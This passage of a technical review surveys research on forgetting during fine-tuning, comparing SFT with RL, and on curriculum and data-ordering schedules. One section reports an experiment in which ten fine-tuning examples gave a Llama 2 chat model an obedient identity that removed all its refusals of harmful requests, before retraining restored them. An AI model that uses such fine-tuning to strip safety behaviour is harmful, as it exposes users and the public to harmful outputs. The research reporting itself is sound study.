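
1–0 Reinforce gives right answers an advantage of 1 and wrong answers 0, so wrong answers have no effect. SimPO trains the model to prefer a supplied right answer to a supplied wrong one. 1–0 Reinforce retained about as much as GRPO, and SimPO about as much as SFT. Retention depended on where the answers came from, and negative examples were neither necessary nor sufficient for GRPO's level of retention.

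Chen, Razin and colleagues tested whether GRPO's way of computing the advantage affects forgetting by comparing it with REINFORCE, an older RL method that uses the raw reward. REINFORCE generally caused little forgetting, but it often learned much less than GRPO, and a model that learns little is likely to forget less. The fairest comparison is Llama on instruction following, where the two methods gained about the same (17.8 and 18.4 points). REINFORCE lost 7.7 points on other tasks, compared with 3.4 for GRPO and 27.8 for SFT. GRPO's advantage calculation may therefore reduce forgetting somewhat, but it doesn't explain most of the difference from SFT.

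In a June 2026 revision of their paper, Lai and colleagues give a third explanation, selective updates. GRPO doesn't update the model on a question when all the sampled answers earn the same reward, so it doesn't push the model towards answers far beyond its ability, whereas SFT always pushes it towards the reference answer. The test of negative examples doesn't rule this out, because 1–0 Reinforce also doesn't update the model on a question it always gets wrong.

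Other results count against this explanation. SFT on the model's own original answers also skips every question the model never answered correctly, yet it still caused severe forgetting. When Lai and colleagues removed such questions before running GRPO, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. Their main evidence for the explanation is that training on hard questions alone became unstable, which concerns learning rather than forgetting. They describe the explanation as empirically motivated and not formally proven.

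The three research teams agree that the KL penalty, a term often added to the RL objective to keep the model close to its starting point, is not the main cause. Shenfeld and colleagues did not use one. Chen, Razin and colleagues found little difference without it, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. When Lai and colleagues removed it, average accuracy over seven tasks fell only from 60.0% to 59.5%, although training became unstable and they had to restart it several times.

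### Learning rate

Several 2026 papers argued that the learning rate explains much of the difference between SFT and RL. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated the experiment in which the Llama 8B model had lost 38.5 points on other tasks after SFT on general knowledge. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched RL on the new task with essentially no forgetting. In another comparison, on tool use, the gentler settings lowered the new-task score by 1.03 points but kept scores on the old tasks 9.27 points higher. Choosing settings only by new-task accuracy would therefore have favored the settings that caused more forgetting.

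Most of the paper's experiments compare supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with self-distillation fine-tuning, an on-policy method that is not reinforcement learning. In self-distillation, the model writes its own answer, and a copy of the model that can see the reference answer supplies target probabilities for each token. With hyperparameters chosen for both learning and retention, the two methods did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. On bar exam questions, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, but it too could cause severe forgetting.

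Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separated the effect of the learning rate from the effect of who wrote the training answers. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights to match the token probabilities of an 8-billion-weight teacher. Either model could write the answers while everything else about the training stayed the same. At a learning rate of 0.00001, average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 0.00005, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whichever model had written the answers. With one of the two loss functions tested, accuracy on the new tasks was 71–73% in every case, so the model trained at the lower rate learned them almost as well.

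This test isolates the effect of on-policy data best because it changes little else, but it doesn't test RL. The teacher came from the same model family as the student, so its answers may have been more similar to the student's own than human-written text or answers from another company's model would be.

A very small experiment gives the same result for learning rate. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained models with 6 million weights on English and then on Spanish until they all reached the same Spanish loss. Models fine-tuned at a lower learning rate forgot less English but needed more steps, and the benefit shrank as the rate fell further.

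Learning rate doesn't explain every result. Shenfeld and colleagues had already tried a range of learning rates and batch sizes for SFT, and RL still did better when they compared the best runs. When Chen, Razin and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for SFT on the model's own answers, the models forgot less but didn't learn the new task as well, even with ten passes through the data instead of two. Most likely, careful tuning removes much of the forgetting attributed to SFT, and on-policy training makes a bad choice of settings less harmful.

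### RL over several stages

Lai and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 vision-language model with 7 billion weights on seven image question-answering tasks in sequence. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, did the same with five more recent tasks and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. The table shows accuracy averaged across tasks, measured just after the model learned each one and again after the last stage. For Lai and colleagues, the first column is the average of each task's best score, calculated from their figures for final accuracy and forgetting.

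| Study | Method | When learned | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | SFT | 64.4 | 54.0 |
| | GRPO | 62.3 | 60.0 |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| | GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| | GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |

RL did better than SFT in both studies, but the second still found substantial forgetting with RL. Mean forgetting over the four earlier tasks, calculated from final average accuracy and learning accuracy, was about 14 points with GRPO and 28 with SFT. On a navigation task, the GRPO model scored 20.8% before any training and 15.3% at the end. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT on visual tasks, but still a noticeable amount.

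Luo, Wang and colleagues suggest the earlier test was too easy. Its datasets were two to seven years older than the model, which may have seen similar material in pretraining. Lai and colleagues' comparison has another weakness, since the learning rate for SFT was ten times the rate for RL. They also ran each sequence only once.

Lai and colleagues included a mixed-training baseline, which most of these studies lack. SFT on all seven tasks together reached 62.9%, and sequential GRPO came within three points of that. But mixing protected only the tasks in the mixture. On MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test outside the training data, the original model scored 47.5%, sequential SFT 30.6%, mixed SFT 33.2% and sequential GRPO 48.3%.

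Luo, Wang and colleagues also question the use of KL on the new task as a predictor. What matters for an old task is how much the model's behaviour has changed on that task's own prompts. They prove that

change in average reward on the old task ≤ B√(HK/2),

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum answer length in tokens and K is the average KL per token, measured on the old task with text that the old model generated. KL on new prompts can stand in for K only if the new and old prompts are similar enough.

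The bound is correct but very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 500 tokens, it guarantees a loss of at most 10 points only if K is below 0.00004. It is a reason to measure KL on old prompts when they are available, but developers can't use it to predict how much forgetting will occur.

### Spurious forgetting

In 2023, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that a fine-tuned model may infer the wrong task from a prompt. According to a summary by Chen, Razin and colleagues, the model has learned several behaviours, and a carefully chosen prompt can recover the right one.

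Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested for surviving knowledge in a model whose training they fully controlled. They invented biographies for 200,000 people, each with six facts, such as a birthday and a university. The experiment had four steps:

1. A new model read statements about 100,000 of the people.
2. It learned to answer questions about the same people.
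3. It learned to answer questions about 20,000 people it had not met before.
4. To test recovery, Zheng and colleagues retrained it for one pass on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half.

In the third step, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. But after the recovery training, it was close to 100% for models taken from those first 150 steps, and 96% for the model at the end of the third step. The recovery questions contained no facts about the people in the test, so the model must have kept those facts in its weights. It had lost the ability to use them to answer the questions, an ability Zheng and colleagues call task alignment.

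The retraining used a lot of data, about 300,000 questions, with six for each person in half of the original group. The test is strong because it used different people from the retraining.

In a safety experiment, far less retraining was enough to recover the lost behavior. Zheng and colleagues started with a Llama 2 chat model that refused every harmful request in a standard test. They trained it on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity, and after ten passes it refused none of the test requests. They then trained it for ten passes on ten other harmful requests, paired with refusals that the original model had written, and it refused about 99% of the test requests.

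### Which layers changed

Zheng and colleagues traced the sudden loss in the biography experiment to the bottom layers, which are nearest the input and include the embedding layer that turns tokens into vectors. The first 150 training steps changed the weights along much the same directions as the original question training and largely undid that training. Later steps moved the weights in different directions, most clearly in the bottom layers. Changes in these layers affect every layer above, so a small shift can alter the final answer without erasing what the upper layers store.

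In one experiment, researchers froze a model's bottom layers while it learned about new people, to see whether it would forget less about the original people. The best version raised final accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44% and kept accuracy on the new people above 99%. Keeping 20% of the old questions in the training data raised accuracy on the original people to 77%, so freezing was only a partial solution.

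In the safety experiment, freezing the bottom six layers cut the share of harmful requests the model obeyed from 99.8% to 1.2%, while freezing three cut it only to 79.6%. But freezing six layers made the results worse when the new training had to teach unfamiliar facts. On a series of ten fact-editing tasks, for example, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 51.5%. Freezing seems to suit training that changes how a model responds more than training that adds knowledge.

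### What fast recovery shows

Recovery tests follow the same reasoning as the savings measure of the 1990s and need the same kind of control. The biography test is convincing because a model that had never learned the facts could not have answered the test questions after retraining. The safety result is harder to interpret, because refusing is a simple behaviour and ten examples might teach it to a model with no earlier safety training. Showing that the original training survived would require giving the same ten examples to such a model and seeing whether it learned more slowly. It would also require checking that the retrained model still answers harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

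As with savings, quick recovery doesn't help people who use the model before anyone retrains it. The developer also has to know which ability is missing, which is hard when nobody has tested for it.

These results also don't show that all forgetting is of this kind. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represented Wikipedia passages unrelated to the fine-tuning task or its answer format. On a scale where 1 means the relationships between passages had not changed, a model trained with RL scored 0.94 and one trained with SFT to similar accuracy scored 0.56. SFT had clearly changed more than the form of the answers. However, a changed representation can still contain the old information, so this measure can't establish how much knowledge was lost.

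Joshi and colleagues found most of the loss on tests where the model writes its own answer, such as coding, maths and refusing harmful requests. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense were fairly stable. This fits the idea that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to use its knowledge more than the knowledge itself, but the two groups of tests also cover different abilities. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same abilities in both formats, which would help separate the effect of the format from the effect of the ability tested.

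## Experiments that order one corpus from easy to hard

Training on one task after another is an extreme kind of ordering. A milder kind reorders a single corpus so that the model trains on easy examples before hard ones. In 1993, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman argued for "starting small", or training a network on simple sentences before complicated ones. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described the general method in 2009 and named it curriculum learning. They hoped for faster training and a better final model.

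### Scores and pacing

A curriculum needs a score for how hard each example is. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) compared three kinds of score for images: a trained model's loss on the image, the point in training after which a model always classifies it correctly, and how reliably models trained without the image classify it correctly. All three ranked the images in much the same order. For text, researchers mostly use easily computed statistics such as length, vocabulary and readability.

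A pacing function g(t) then sets how many examples are available at step t, and each batch is a random sample from the g(t) easiest examples. A linear pacing function might start with the easiest 20% of the data and reach the full set 80% of the way through training. Batches 40% of the way through training would come from the easiest 60%.

Some curricula start with easy examples and add harder ones later, keeping the easy ones in the pool until the end. Most experiments on pretraining language models instead sort the whole corpus from easy to hard and go through it once, so the model sees the easiest text only at the start. This makes forgetting a much greater risk.

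One argument for putting easy examples first is that hard examples may give noisier gradients. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, use a standard result for a simple bowl-shaped loss. With a constant learning rate η, the expected squared distance from the best weights after t steps is at most

(1 − μη)ᵗ × (squared distance at the start) + (η/μ)σ²,

where μ measures how steeply the loss curves and σ² is the variance of the gradients. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second does not. Holding back examples with highly variable gradients lowers σ² early on. It does nothing for the end of training, when all the hard examples arrive together.

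A network learns some examples before others even when the data is shuffled. Wu and colleagues compared 142 combinations of architecture and training procedure and found that similar networks learned the same images early and the same images late. Ordering the data in advance may therefore add little.

### Thousands of orderings for image classifiers

Wu and colleagues trained more than 25,000 image classifiers. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, they combined 180 pacing functions with three orders: easy to hard, hard to easy, and random. They ran each of the 540 combinations three times on each dataset. The random order was a useful control because its pool of images also grew over time, but images were added without regard to difficulty.

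After about 100 passes through the data, the three orders did almost equally well. Many of the combinations beat the average of ordinary training runs, but some would do so by luck in a search this large. Wu and colleagues therefore trained 540 ordinary models, put them in groups of three and used the best group as a baseline. No curriculum was significantly better than this baseline, and the highest mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from a random order.

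Easy-to-hard order did help when training was short, and it helped more at 352 steps (about one pass through the data) than at 1,760 steps (about five passes). At 352 steps, random order with a growing pool of images also beat ordinary training, so some of the gain came from using fewer images more often.

The other case where a curriculum helped was mislabelled data. Wu and colleagues scrambled 20–80% of the labels in CIFAR-100, and easy-to-hard order then did much better than the alternatives at every noise level. A wrong label is hard to predict, so mislabelled images tend to count as difficult. At 20% and 60% noise, the best schedules never used the mislabelled images, so the curriculum acted as a filter. Filtering out the hardest examples helps if they are mistakes, but it would reduce coverage if they were a rare kind of data that the model is supposed to handle.

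Pretraining a language model resembles both of these cases, since developers usually make a single pass through very messy text. Even so, curricula have had mixed results in pretraining. *Level Up* (2026), which proposes a new way to measure difficulty, lists several curricula that failed to beat the baseline in BabyLM, a challenge to pretrain language models in ways inspired by child development.

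### Sorting web text

Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, trained more than 200 language models to find out which curricula help. In their strictest test, a model with half a billion weights made one pass through 10 billion tokens of English web text. They sorted the text by one of six scores and compared each resulting model with one trained on the same text in shuffled order. They measured average accuracy on eight benchmarks of common sense, language understanding, reading and knowledge.

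Five of the six sorted runs were ahead of the shuffled model for roughly the first 4 billion tokens. Most of the leads then shrank, and by the end the sorted models were level with the shuffled one or slightly better. Sorting by variety of vocabulary worked best. That run's peak accuracy was 1.8% above the shuffled model's, and it got there in 17.9% fewer steps.

The exception was Flesch Reading Ease, a readability score, where the model trained on sorted data started behind and slowly caught up. Higher Flesch scores mean easier text, and Zhang and colleagues describe sorting every score in ascending order, so this run may have gone from hard to easy.

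Several runs peaked early and then declined. Sorting by perplexity, a measure of how badly another language model predicts the text, gave strong results early and clearly worse ones later. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the text with the highest perplexity is often junk. Forgetting of the earlier, easier text could cause the same decline, and an average over eight benchmarks can't separate the two explanations.

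A model that peaks early has not yet seen the hardest data, so its lead might come from filtering rather than order. Zhang and colleagues checked this for three curricula by taking only the data that the model had seen before its peak, shuffling it and training a new model on it. The new models beat the ordinary shuffled baseline, so filtering helped somewhat. The sorted models did better still on the same data, which is the best evidence in the study that order itself matters.

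The savings in training time (18% to 45% across the study) look larger than the gains in accuracy because accuracy rises slowly late in training. Even a small lead therefore lets a model reach the baseline's best score much sooner. The benchmarks were also hard for models this small. A half-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues trained to compare two kinds of hardware did no better than guessing, scoring 49% on a test with two options per question and 19% on a science test with mostly four. However, they repeated six of the better curricula twice more, and the leads persisted on average.

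The largest and most consistent gains came from using the curriculum only as a warm-up. After 10 billion sorted tokens, the model trained on 10 billion new tokens in shuffled order and finished up to 3.5% ahead of a model that had seen shuffled text throughout. The lead was 2.0% for a model with 3 billion weights. This design is much safer for coverage than a full sort because training ends on the whole mixture.

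### A hidden sequence of sources

Elgaar and Amiri trained for far longer, on 300 billion tokens. They used the Pythia models, a family built for research on training, in sizes from 14 million to 1 billion weights. The text came from the Pile, which combines web pages, code, scientific papers, patents and other sources. They cut it into samples of 2,048 tokens and sorted these by the average age at which people learn the words, by word frequency, or by the variety of verbs. Every order used the same samples.

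In the smallest models, random order gave noisier gradients than the curricula. In models of up to 160 million weights, the output layer also deteriorated late in training under random order, but not under the curricula. These differences had mostly gone at 410 million weights and were small at 1 billion, where Elgaar and Amiri tested only the verb score. They tried reversing the verb order only in a 31-million-weight model, and this removed much of the gain in accuracy.

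Some effects on particular skills were positive and others negative, and they also shrank with size. The table shows the curriculum's accuracy minus that of random order, in points, on two tests of English grammar.

| Curriculum and test | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb variety, on a type of "wh" question | +12.2 | +18.7 | +13.6 | +1.2 | −1.5 |
| Word frequency, on superlative quantifiers such as "at least" | −26.4 | −0.5 | −31.7 | −14.8 | +3.5 |

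On superlative quantifiers, all three curricula did worse than random order on average, including the verb order that helped with questions. Elgaar and Amiri chose these tests because the differences were large, and the scores vary a lot from one model size to the next, so the individual figures are not very reliable. But they show that a curriculum can improve one skill while damaging another. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) fits the trend with size. It found that early data can impair a small model's ability to learn from later data, and that large models are much less affected.

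The Pythia runs are hard to interpret mainly because sorting the Pile by difficulty also sorted it by source. The frequency curriculum put more code from GitHub and more questions from Stack Exchange near the start, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages near the end. It started with rare words because code and tables are full of rare strings but are easy for a model to predict. Across the Pile, text with more common words tended to have a higher loss (correlation 0.73).

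A curriculum that appeared to run from easy to hard was therefore partly a sequence of data families, with code gradually giving way to web pages. Elgaar and Amiri say they can't tell whether their effects come from difficulty, the changing mixture of sources or both. Their tests cover grammar, science questions and common sense, so they don't show whether the final models had become worse at code. The end of each sorted corpus also had problems. The last samples in the corpora sorted by frequency and by age included long repetitions and lists of search keywords, and the last in the corpus sorted by verb variety included Spanish–English verb lists.

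One suggestion is to sort the examples within each source, and another is to match the mixture of sources at every point in training. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a small model trained on a tight budget, describes a curriculum that sorts the examples within each source and keeps the proportions of the sources fixed.

### Small steps at the end

Forgetting favours the data at the end of a corpus, but the learning rate usually has the opposite effect. Developers lower it towards zero during training, which shrinks the noise term (η/μ)σ² in the bound above but also means that the data placed last gets the smallest updates. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) ran a large set of experiments and found that lowering the learning rate linearly to zero worked best.

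Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* that learning rate decay is why sorted data has so often disappointed. They sorted text by quality rather than difficulty, with the best text last, and trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens. With a constant learning rate, the sorted model reached a clearly lower validation loss than the shuffled one. This advantage mostly disappeared when the rate fell from 0.003 to 0.00001, and it shrank further as the decay lasted longer or the final rate was lower.

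To fix this, they keep the learning rate high and average the weights from the last six saved checkpoints, which also smooths out noise but doesn't shrink the updates. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

| Learning rate | Shuffled | Sorted, best text last |
|---|---|---|
| Falls throughout training (cosine) | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Constant, then falls near the end | 50.56 | 50.34 |
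| Constant, with averaged checkpoints | 49.94 | 50.95 |

The best sorted model beat the best shuffled one by only 0.39 points, which could easily be chance. The lead grew to about 1.6 points in a more realistic setting, where training moved from lower-quality text to a smaller set of better text and combined averaging with a moderate decay.

The choice of validation set also favours the sorted order. Luo, Sun and colleagues measured validation loss on the highest-scoring documents, the kind the curriculum puts last. When they reversed the order at a constant learning rate, the loss on these documents rose as training moved on to poorer text. They attributed this to the training data drifting away from the validation set, and it looks like ordinary forgetting within a single corpus. The model trained in sorted order may have got worse on average web text in the same way, but a validation set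 of top documents wouldn't show it.

Learning-rate decay can't fully explain the weak results of curricula. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed learning rate, and most of the curricula's early leads still faded.

### Where in training a model remembers best

Recency and step size can be combined in one formula. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, start from the fact that AdamW shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, by a factor of 1 − ηλ, where λ is a setting called weight decay. The share of the update from batch i that remains in the final weights is

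cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ)(1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ)…(1 − η_Tλ),

where T is the last step. The first factor reflects the size of the step when the model saw the batch, and the others reflect everything that came later. If the learning rate is constant, c is largest for the last batch. If the rate falls to zero, so does the first factor, and the peak moves to an earlier point. For a straight-line decay to zero, it comes when a fraction √τ of training remains, where τ = 1/(ηλT) and η is the peak rate. With τ = 0.04, for example, that is a fifth of the way back from the end. In practice, the peak is somewhat later, because early updates also lose their value as the rest of the weights change.

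The researchers tested how much a finished model retained by measuring its loss on its own training batches, in the order it had seen them. Although the data was shuffled, its loss on early batches was about the same as on text it had never seen. Shuffling therefore does not stop a model from forgetting particular documents, but it does keep the model from forgetting a family of data, because new examples of that family keep arriving.

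They then trained ten models on 50 billion tokens each, placing 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of each run. With a schedule that dropped the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, the best place for the code was just before the drop. The final model also retained the training batches from that point best.

*Octen-WebGR* (2026), which trains models to retrieve web pages, found a similar pattern with weight decay switched off. How much the model forgot an example depended on the sum of the learning rates over the steps after it saw that example, and the number of steps predicted forgetting poorly. Examples followed by 5,900 steps at a very low learning rate were remembered as well as later ones. Without weight decay, this forgetting must come from later updates interfering with earlier ones.

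### Speed, final quality and coverage

An experiment that sorts one corpus can show fairly directly whether a model learns faster, but an early lead may not last until the learning rate has fallen. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared three learning-rate schedules and found that the loss under one of them stayed higher for most of training, then dropped quickly and finished level with the others, so comparing the models partway through would have been misleading. In the same report, adding more curated text in the last 10% of training helped with the schedule that decayed late but slightly lowered the score with a cosine schedule.

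A fair test of final quality should therefore tune the learning rate separately for each order. Elgaar and Amiri used the original Pythia settings for every order, and settings chosen for shuffled data may work less well for a curriculum. The starting model also matters. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) found that the differences between curricula on a set of artificial tasks shrank as the amount of prior pretraining increased, perhaps because there was less left to improve. On that evidence, sorting a fine-tuning dataset by difficulty should matter less for a well-trained model than these pretraining results suggest.

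These studies provide the least evidence about coverage, because most report only one average or one validation loss. Two that tested different kinds of data separately both found that the model got worse on some kinds. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for maths and search, describes sorting general text from simple to complex vocabulary while mixing in code and maths separately. The model became better at predicting code and maths, but worse at predicting general text, by 0.03 to 0.09 bits per byte. General text was the only kind the developers had sorted. In later stages, they trained on the full mixture, unsorted.

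*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports a test with a fixed amount of maths text and a model already trained on web pages. With a constant learning rate, saving all the maths for the end gave the lowest loss on maths. When the rate fell throughout, starting the maths earlier and mixing it with web text gave a lower loss on maths than saving it for the end. Under both learning rate schedules, the more the maths was concentrated at the end, the higher the loss on web pages.

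## Experiments that train on one kind of data before another

Sorting a corpus by difficulty can separate its sources by accident. Some researchers separate kinds of data on purpose, because they expect practice on one kind to make another easier to learn. The strongest results for this approach come from a planning experiment by Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*

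### Graphs before words

Each problem lists the steps of an everyday job, how long each step takes and which steps must come before others. If any number of steps can happen at once, the shortest possible time is the length of the longest chain of steps that depend on each other. To mow a lawn, for example, someone gets the mower out (5 minutes), checks the fuel (5) and the parts (15), starts the mower (5) and mows (60). The two checks can happen at the same time, so the answer is 85 minutes. Lin and colleagues wrote three versions of every problem: one in ordinary words, one as a graph that lists which step leads to which, and one as a Python program with its inputs. The same calculation solves all three.

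They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on 1,364 problems using GRPO, the RL method described earlier, and tested it on 225 new problems stated in words.

| Training | Accuracy on problems in words |
|---|---|
| Graphs for 40 steps, then words for 40 | 78.2% |
| Words for 80 steps | 69.8% |
| Words for 40 steps | 53.8% |
| Words for 40 steps, then graphs for 40 | 43.1% |
| Graphs and words mixed, 40 steps | 38.2% |
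| Code for 40 steps, then words for 40 | 38.2% |

The fairest baseline is the model trained for 80 steps on words, which the staged model beat by 8.4 points, or 19 problems. The difference was statistically significant, but the test accounts only for the choice of questions, not for variation between training runs. That variation may be large, since a model with 3 billion weights scored 47.1% after 40 steps on words, less than the smaller model's 53.8%.

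The 40-point lead over mixed training is much less certain. Lin and colleagues say they kept the training budget the same, but they report 40 steps for the mixed run and 80 for the staged one, which would mean the mixed model had half as much training. Only an 80-step mixed run would show how much of the gap comes from the order of the data.

After training on graphs alone, the model still could not solve problems in words and instead added up all the times. The benefit appeared once training on words began, when the reward rose much as it had for graphs. On the lawn problem, a model trained only on words followed the chain through the fuel check and answered 75 minutes, while the model trained on graphs first compared both chains and answered 85.

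Lin and colleagues conclude that the first stage helps with the second only if the model learns the first one well. The model learned graphs quickly, but after 40 steps on code it solved only 33.8% of code problems, and starting with code was worse than skipping it. A first stage that combined graphs and code reached 52.2%, and the model then scored 53.3% on words.

The benefit also depended on RL. With ordinary SFT, accuracy was 23.6% after two passes through the word problems, 24.4% after four, and 24.9% after two passes through the graphs and two through the word problems. Training with RL on the graphs and then with SFT on another model's worked solutions to the word problems gave 46.2%.

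The main comparison doesn't report how well the staged model could still solve graph problems. Lin and colleagues did test it on these problems, since they report correlations between its successes on them and the similarity of the training problems, but the correlations don't show its accuracy. The study is therefore good evidence about learning a target but provides little evidence about coverage. The reverse order suggests that forgetting was possible in this setting. A separate run scored 53.8% after 40 steps on words, so the 40 steps on graphs that followed in the reverse order probably lowered the score by about 11 points.

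### Small puzzles before large ones

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, did test their model again on the earlier data. Their puzzle is a list of links between 2n points, which form either one ring or two equal rings. The model must decide whether two given points are connected, which it can only do by following n links. A model with 10 million weights trained only on puzzles of size n = 7 had learned nothing useful after 100,000 steps.

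The researchers then added smaller puzzles, from size 2 upwards, in three ways:

- With all sizes mixed equally from the start, accuracy on size 7 began to rise within 30,000 steps.
- With a growing pool, training began on size 2 and added the next size whenever accuracy reached 95%. The model reached high accuracy slightly sooner than with mixing, although its first progress on size 7 came later.
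- With one size at a time, the model learned size 7 faster than with the growing pool, but forgot the smaller sizes.

The extra speed probably came from the last stage, where every example was of size 7, compared with one in six in the growing pool. A developer would choose this schedule if they needed only size 7, but not if they needed every size. Most of the benefit came from including small puzzles at all, since the model could learn size 7 even when the sizes were simply mixed together.

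### School maths, level by level

Language models also lose some accuracy on easy problems as they train on hard ones. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks*, using three instruction-tuned models and three sets of maths problems. They ranked difficulty by answer length and divided GSM8K into four levels, the competition problems in MATH into five, and a set of Chinese school problems called cn_k12 into four. They trained each model on one level at a time, from easiest to hardest, and tested it on every level after each stage.

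Their measure is the percentage fall from a model's average accuracy just after learning each level to its final average accuracy. The printed formula has the opposite sign from the results. Each entry below gives the mean of four runs, first for the plain curriculum and then for the paper's proposed remedy. Negative values mean that training on later levels improved accuracy on earlier ones.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | cn_k12 |
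|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 1.06% → −1.03% | 2.38% → −0.75% | 1.46% → −0.95% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.62% → −0.66% | 1.14% → −0.28% | 1.57% → −1.13% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.47% → −0.28% | 1.83% → −0.07% | 1.47% → −1.41% |

The largest loss, 2.38%, is about 1.7 points of accuracy. This is far smaller than the collapse in the customer-support sequence, and smaller than the loss between Chen and colleagues' pairs of maths skills.

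The remedy builds on Elastic Weight Consolidation, the penalty on moving important weights mentioned earlier. While training on level t, counted from zero, the model minimises

loss on level t + (γ/t) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,previous)²,

where θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ,previous is its value after the previous level, Fᵢ is its estimated importance and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The first level has no penalty. Dividing by t weakens the penalty as the problems get harder, so that the model can still learn from them. Yang, Wu and colleagues estimate Fᵢ from a small set of training examples, adding 100 after each level. They choose these with an influence function, which estimates how much each example affects the model.

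This turned the loss into a slight gain in all nine cases, which the paper describes as a 162% average reduction in forgetting. Accuracy over the whole test set rose in eight cases, and the average gain across all nine was 0.9 points. Adding 100 random examples from the previous level, however, increased forgetting in seven of the nine.

The learning rates were very low, between 0.00000001 and 0.00000015, because higher rates caused accuracy to fall sharply on every level. The models were already good at such problems, and training on a level did not consistently improve accuracy on that level. Small losses in accuracy are expected when the weights hardly change. The comparison also didn't include a model trained on all levels mixed together, so it can't show whether the curriculum was worth using.

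The paper includes a proof that curricula must cause forgetting. It models each level's loss as a bowl with its lowest point in a different place, so training to the bottom of the last bowl leaves some loss on the other levels. But mixed training would also leave some loss, because no set of weights can be at the bottom of every bowl. The paper states that its penalty can reduce forgetting to zero at full strength, but in its equations the full-strength penalty leads to a weighted average of the lowest points. This is the mixed-training solution, and the loss there is still above zero. The proof is better read as showing that such penalties work by pulling the model towards that solution.

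### Linear functions before quadratic ones

Some schedules separate the families at first and mix them later. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with full separation and full mixing. They trained small transformers to do in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Each prompt contained input-output pairs from an unknown function, and the model had to predict the output for a new input.

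The sequential schedule used only linear functions for the first half of training and only quadratic ones for the second. The partly mixed schedule also began with linear functions, then used both kinds equally. The random schedule used both kinds throughout. In the tests, each prompt switched from one kind of function to the other partway through, and the model had to predict the next value of the later function. Examples from before the switch therefore misled the model, and those after it helped it recover.

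When prompts switched from linear to quadratic, the sequential model recovered fastest and most completely, and the random model did worst. When prompts switched from quadratic to linear, the sequential model did much worse than before, while the other two each did about as well in both directions. Rød and colleagues interpret the sequential model's worse performance as catastrophic forgetting of linear functions.

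Its advantage on quadratic functions may have the same cause, since linear examples are less likely to mislead a model that has become bad at recognising linear functions. Testing only switches from linear to quadratic functions would have made this look like robustness and hidden the decline on linear functions.

The partly mixed schedule is the most interesting for coverage. It used quadratic functions for only a quarter of its training, compared with half for the other two schedules, yet it recovered better than the random model on quadratic functions and showed little sign of forgetting linear ones. However, the error bars cover repeated tests, not repeated training runs, so they don't show how reliably one schedule beats another.

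### Mixtures that fade

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, gradually changed the proportions of two families of sequences and never removed either. Their two-layer transformer saw four labelled strings of symbols and had to label a fifth. In one family the label was always the first symbol of the string, and in the other it was always the last. The two rules give the same string different labels, but the labelled examples show which rule applies.

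The first group of models trained on an even mixture throughout. The second group began with 90% copy-last sequences, moved gradually to an even mixture between the 10th and 90th passes through the data, and trained on that mixture for 30 more passes. All 100 models in the second group reached at least 90% accuracy on new sequences under both rules, compared with 22 of the 100 in the first group. The other 78 memorised their training sequences and scored about 50% on new ones, which a model can get by copying either end of the sequence at random.

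With new sequences in every pass, 19 of 20 models succeeded with the fading mixture and none of 20 with the even one, so memorisation of a fixed training set doesn't fully explain the difference. The order of the rules didn't matter much, since all 30 models that began mostly with copy-first sequences succeeded.

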